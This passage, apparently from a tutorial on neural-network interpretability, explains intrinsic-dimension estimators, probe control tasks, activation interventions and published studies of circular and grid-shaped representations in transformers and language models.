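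Spectral distances also share a weakness with t-SNE. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the neighbour graph unchanged, so a ring that accounts for a tiny part of the variance can score as highly as a large one. A researcher who finds a loop this way should report its share of the variance. If the activations are ordered, the researcher should also run the whole procedure on smooth surrogates, because neither the score nor the persistence has a natural cut-off for significance.

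### Measuring the dimension of a surface

When activations seem to lie on a curve or a thin sheet, researchers often estimate their dimension. The participation ratio uses the PCA eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

The participation ratio measures how many directions the data fill as a whole. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of their squares. If the variance is spread equally over $m$ directions, the ratio is $m$. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is $6^2/18=2$.

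The two-nearest-neighbour estimator measures local dimension, which is closer to what intrinsic dimension means. For each point, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest, giving a ratio $\mu_i$. If points are spread evenly in a small region of $d$ dimensions, the probability that $\mu_i$ exceeds $x$ is $x^{-d}$, and the estimate is

$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\mu_i}$$

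Suppose five points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.0. Their natural logarithms add up to 2.42, so the estimated dimension is $5/2.42\approx2.1$. In higher dimensions, the two distances tend to be more nearly equal, so the ratios are closer to 1. The median ratio is 2 on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

The two measures give different values for curved shapes. A circle has a local dimension of 1, because movement along it can only be forwards or backwards, but it fills two directions of space. A curve that winds through 100 directions can have a participation ratio of 100 even though its local dimension is 1. The table gives approximate expected values for four simple cases.

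| Data | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random points on a flat circle | 2 | 1 |
| Random points on the surface of a ball | 3 | 2 |
| Random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions | 2.5 | 115 |
| 1,000 samples of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions | 800 | 350 |

The random walk has a low participation ratio because its first component dominates, but its local estimate is high because a typical point's two nearest neighbours are the points just before and after it, at almost equal distances. The local estimator assumes that neighbours are scattered independently. The walk violates this assumption, and successive tokens in a text may too. Duplicate prompts also break the estimator, because the nearest distance is then zero.

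The last row shows the effect of few samples. For pure noise, the participation ratio is about $nd/(n+d)$, so it reaches 2,900 with 10,000 samples and 3,900 with 100,000. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) is about this problem. The local estimate improves far more slowly as samples are added, because densely filling a high-dimensional region takes an enormous number of points.

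A little noise can push the local estimate up instead. If 1,000 points lie on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are about 0.006 apart. Noise of only 0.01 in each of 50 dimensions moves every point by about 0.07, so the nearest neighbours reflect the noise rather than the circle. The generalised ratios estimator, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours. In this example, the hundredth neighbour is about 0.3 away, far enough that the distance depends more on the circle's shape than on the noise.

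*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of language models' activations for 5,436 image captions. It made 12 estimates, roughly doubling the neighbourhood size each time, because no single size reliably gives the right dimension. An estimate that is stable over a range of sizes is more credible than one based only on the two nearest neighbours.

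The estimated dimension also depends on how local estimates are averaged. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes estimators that first calculate a dimension around each point. One method averages the inverses of these values and then inverts the result. If half the points have a local dimension of 2 and half have 50, this gives 3.8, while an ordinary average gives 26. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) discards the largest tenth of the neighbour ratios to limit the influence of outliers, which also changes the estimate. Dimensions from different studies are hard to compare without these details.

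*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six language models it examined. This could mean that these layers combine information in more varied ways. But in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte (2026) argues from theory and experiments that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of a network's representations, and looks for other factors behind the reported patterns.

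In a plain layered network, a layer that computes a smooth function can bend or flatten the surface its inputs lie on, but it can't turn a two-dimensional surface into a three-dimensional one. If the estimated dimension rises from one layer to the next, something other than the true dimension must have changed, such as the curvature or the density of the points. The argument is less clear-cut for transformers, because attention brings in information from other tokens, which can add dimensions to a single token's activation.

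The researcher can compare the dimension estimates with those from a null model. After removing duplicates and taking one token from each text, the researcher draws as many points as there are remaining activations from a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, and runs the local estimator on both sets. The Gaussian matches the activations' variance along every principal component but has no curved surface. If the activations give a clearly lower estimate over several neighbourhood sizes, their low dimension is not just a result of a few large components or a small sample. Tight clusters could also lower the estimate, so the researcher should repeat the comparison within each cluster before concluding that the activations lie on a surface.

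## Does the network use the structure that the picture shows?

A pattern in a layer's activations can pass every test against chance and still play no part in what the network computes. Later layers read an activation through their weights, and weights can ignore a direction however much the activations vary along it. Suppose a network's output is $w\cdot x$ for an activation $x$, and the first principal component $v_1$ is at right angles to $w$. Moving the activation a distance $t$ along that component gives

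$$w\cdot(x+tv_1)=w\cdot x+t\,(w\cdot v_1)=w\cdot x$$

The output stays the same even if the component explains 90% of the variance. PCA cannot show this because it uses only the activations, not the weights.

Researchers use probes to test whether the activations contain some information, and interventions to test whether the output depends on it.

### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe learns a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$, and assigns an activation $x$ to the class with the largest entry in $Ax+b$. As with any projection fitted to labels, the researcher has to test the probe on activations that were not used to train it.

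Held-out testing does not remove every shortcut. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe might use grammatical information in the activations, or it might identify the word and rely on a memorised part of speech. To measure how well a probe could memorise, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. They call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

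| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words. Both do well on random tags in new sentences because most of the words in those sentences also appeared in training. Testing only on words that were absent from training would prevent the probes from relying on memorised tags.

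Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's probe was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may be more accurate only because words are easier to recognise there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.48% on them, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection is a strong one, because activations contain the identity of the word, and a method that is good at extracting information from activations will extract that too. A control task is more useful for ruling out a particular shortcut than for grading probes.

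Recent studies choose their controls this way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched (copied into another run). Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels of whole sequences, and its control probes stayed at chance. On a task with two answers, they scored about 0.50, while the real probes scored almost 1.

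Shuffled labels don't replace the comparison with an untrained network, which shows whether a probe's success depends on training.

### Moving an activation

A probe that passes all these controls still shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, the researcher changes the activation and runs the remaining layers. Suppose a picture shows the weekdays on a circle, and let $P$ project activations onto the plane of that circle. To replace Monday with Thursday in the activation $x$, the researcher computes

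$$x'=x-Px+Px_{\text{Thu}}$$

where $x_{\text{Thu}}$ is an activation for Thursday. If the network uses the plane to identify the day, its answer to "two days after Monday" should change from Wednesday to Saturday. A change to some other day would not confirm the claim.

The comparison needs random moves of the same length, since a large enough move in any direction will disturb the output. But random moves are a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4{,}096}=1/64$, so a random move changes the activation very little along the few directions that matter for a task. A stricter control moves the activation the same distance along a direction in which real activations vary for an unrelated reason.

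### Circles for modular addition

The most complete test of a circle comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which the answer to $a+b$ is the remainder after division by a fixed number, as when adding hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all sums modulo 113, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. In such networks, PCA of the token embeddings often shows the numbers on a circle. The claim is that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

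Nanda and colleagues tested this with a Fourier transform, which splits the embeddings into waves of different frequencies. A wave of frequency $k$ places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/113$. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the network adds angles, its score for each possible answer $c$ should be

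$$\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

with some weight $\alpha_k$ for each frequency. This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

The network needs several circles because a single circle separates the answers poorly. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because the two are $14\times8/113=112/113$ of a turn apart, which is almost a full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores 1.4.

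The interventions supported the claim. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the hidden layer, where the sines and cosines of the five frequencies take up ten directions. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

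Networks whose activations form circles can still add in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of small network trained on sums modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention. PCA showed circles in both. The network with ordinary attention multiplied the coordinates of the two numbers to add their angles (the Clock algorithm). The other took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and used its direction from the centre (the Pizza algorithm).

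On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. Other pairs that add up to 4 on the clock, where 16 counts as 4, have midpoints in the same direction or, like 7 and 9, in the opposite one. The midpoint's direction therefore gives the sum, with opposite directions giving the same sum. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

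This weakness gives a prediction that separates the algorithms. For a circle of frequency $k$, the scores should be

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad\text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w=2\pi k/59$. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle at a time from the fixed-attention network. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. Nothing in the PCA picture distinguishes the two.

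The fixed-attention network also had circles that it hardly used. Three of its six circles gave 99.7% accuracy on their own, while the other three gave only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the weaker three helped early in training and that the network later stopped using them, though they remained visible in the embeddings. Networks can also do the task without a circle, since only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings.

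*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these networks share an algorithm at a more abstract level. If so, the disagreement is partly about how much detail to use when describing a computation, but the two formulas still predict different errors.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Large language models also contain circles, but what these circles do has been much harder to establish. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the directions found by sparse autoencoders and projected activations onto each group. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some of the projections showed the weekdays or months in order around a circle.

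They first asked whether a two-dimensional pattern $f$ is really two simpler features drawn together. Their separability index rotates the picture and finds the smallest mutual information between the two axes:

$$S(f)=\min_{\text{rotations}}I(a;b)$$

In a round Gaussian cloud, one coordinate says nothing about the other, so the index is 0 and the pattern splits into two independent features. On a circle, one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, so the index is high. The mixture index looks for features that never occur together, by finding the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line:

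$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\;\Pr\!\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right)$$

If half the points lie along one axis and half along the other, this value is at least 0.5. Among 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th on a combination of the two indices. The measures describe the shape of the data, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, and involve no intervention.

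GPT-2 has the circles but does only about as well as guessing on questions about days and months. It correctly answered 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 equivalent questions about months, where guessing would give about 7 and 12. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

Engels and colleagues therefore intervened on Mistral and Llama. They fitted a circle within the first five principal components of the activations at the day or month word, moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in one Mistral layer, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

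This is good evidence that the models read the day from that plane, but weaker evidence that they calculate by going around the circle. If the seven days were at any seven distinct positions in the plane, later layers could still identify the day, and moving an activation from one position to another would still change the answer.

The circle could plausibly arise without any calculation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. It proves that this symmetry produces circles in word-embedding models, using mathematics that resembles that of PCA on a closed sequence. The geometry remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that contained two months, which they show can happen if a hidden variable controls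 which words occur together. The season could be such a variable, since words like "snow" would still connect December with January.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, and the model appears to compute $6+8=14$ in base-10 arithmetic before converting 14 to February. They trained a method to locate the directions that carry the sum and patched those directions between prompts.

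Patching the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Patching in the other direction, from the months question into an addition, made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Over 60% of these patches gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were 100 too high. The model also distinguished 9 from 21. A calculation on a circle of twelve months would have merged them, because both correspond to September.

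The location of the circle fits this account. The model combines the two numbers at layer 18, at the last token of the question, but a probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues traced most of layer 18's contribution to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its MLP. Zeroing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP left accuracy at 86%.

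The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can read the month from a circle at the word "August" and then do the arithmetic elsewhere without that circle. Llama does its sums with circles that have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which a picture of the months would not show. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition questions in one model, so other models may calculate differently.

The curve between the days needs a separate test. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated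 to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by about as much as clock times did.

They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour it predicted while they moved the activation for Wednesday.

| Move, all of equal length | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Halfway along the circle to the next or previous day | less than 0.02 hours |
| Random direction at right angles to the circle | less than 0.03 hours |
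| Off the circle, towards "early" | −1.8 hours |
| Off the circle, towards "late" | +1.1 hours |

Moving along the circle changed the predicted hour no more than moving in a random direction did. The last two rows make this null result convincing, because they show that a move of this size can change the predicted hour when it is in the right direction.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the whole circle at layer 2. The model's response changed little near each day and quickly between days, more like seven separate states than a continuous scale. An earlier study had reported smooth changes, but it moved activations at layer 28, close to the output, where later layers have little chance to turn smooth changes into steps. Some of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, but a weaker pattern remained without those scores. Because the seven days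 are a discrete set, this result may not apply to continuous quantities such as colour.

### Grids from random walks

In the third case, the pattern forms while the model reads. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Core Francisco Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words from a random walk over the grid, so each word was a grid neighbor of the one before. After about 1,400 words, they averaged the recent activations for each word and plotted the averages with PCA. The words appeared in a grid like the hidden one.

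To measure the match without the picture, they used the Dirichlet energy, which in its basic form is

$$E=\sum_{(i,j)\text{ neighbours}}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$. Low energy means that neighbours on the grid have similar activations. It needs a correction for scale, since shrinking all the activations would also lower it. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. Park, Lee and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its activations to reflect the grid, and that this allows it to do the task.

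*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 blog post, offers a simpler explanation. The model could succeed by copying earlier word pairs. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Every copied pair is a valid step. Attention heads called previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each activation, and other attention heads, called induction heads, use it to find what followed the current word before.

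The post tested this by switching off heads and measuring the probability the model gave to valid next words. A model that divided the probability equally among all 16 words would score about 0.20.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid words | Grid in the PCA picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Still there |
| 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |
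| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |

The row for induction heads is the most informative. The grid remained when those heads were switched off, but performance collapsed, so the grid is not enough for the task. The row for previous-token heads can't show that the grid is necessary, because switching those heads off also removes input that the induction heads depend on.

The previous-token heads could also create the grid as a side effect. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so these heads mix a little of each neighbour into a word's average activation. The post tested whether this is enough to produce a grid by giving each word a random vector of 4,096 numbers and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors. PCA showed no structure before this single step and a clear grid after it.

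We can calculate the size of the effect if the random vectors are exactly perpendicular and equally long. The averaging step raises the variance explained by the first two components from 13% to 37%. It lowers the average squared distance between neighbours from 100% to 57% of the average over all pairs. Simple averaging therefore lowers the energy too, so low energy is not evidence that a model has inferred the layout of the grid.

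The post points out gaps in this explanation. Real heads transform what they copy rather than simply adding it. They are also active from the start, although the grid appears only after many words. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) gives a theory of how repeated averaging across the context could produce such a picture, including the slight squeezing at its edges.

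Other evidence is consistent with the model doing more than copying. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two different graphs and found both layouts at once, in separate sets of principal components. Patching activations in late layers almost fully transferred the model's preference for one graph. They conclude that copying and real inference about the graph run in parallel. The patching result is limited evidence for inference, because late activations largely determine the output however they were produced. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models have difficulty using such layouts for other tasks, which is a reason to doubt that the model makes much use of the grid.

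### Where interventions go wrong

An intervention can push an activation to a place that no real input would reach. Later layers were never trained on such activations, so their response may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. Engels and colleagues' points at the centre of the circle have this problem, and the parts of the circle between weekdays may have it too. Gupta and colleagues took activations from 49,678 passages of web text ending in a weekday. After they removed the shifts that the preceding words caused for all seven days alike, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

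A change to an activation can be too large even when its direction is right. Feucht and colleagues successfully steered the model's sums by enlarging the relevant circles to ten times their normal radius. The need for such a large change suggests that other parts of the activation were counteracting it. A simple check is to measure how far the altered activation lies from the nearest real one and compare this with the usual distance between real activations.

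A null result can also mislead, because networks often have more than one route to an answer. Suppose two heads each add 10 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer scores 3. Removing either head leaves the right answer ahead by 10 to 3, so accuracy doesn't change, although the network uses both. The researcher would see the right answer's score drop, and could also test both heads together. Engels and colleagues replaced everything in the activation except the circle with its average, partly to keep such backups from affecting the answer. Their result shows that the circle can be enough to determine the answer, but not that the model needs it.

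Removing a direction has the same problem. The full title of *Refit the Probe* states that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". If the network also holds the information along other directions, the output may hardly change. Training a new probe after the removal shows whether the information is gone.

Interventions need randomised controls as much as probes do, especially when a method finds the directions to change by training on the network's outputs. A flexible search may find a direction that changes the output as desired even if the network has learned no such mechanism. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how often this happens. Researchers can also find the directions on one task and test them on another. Feucht and colleagues did this by fitting probes to ordinary addition and using them to change answers about months.
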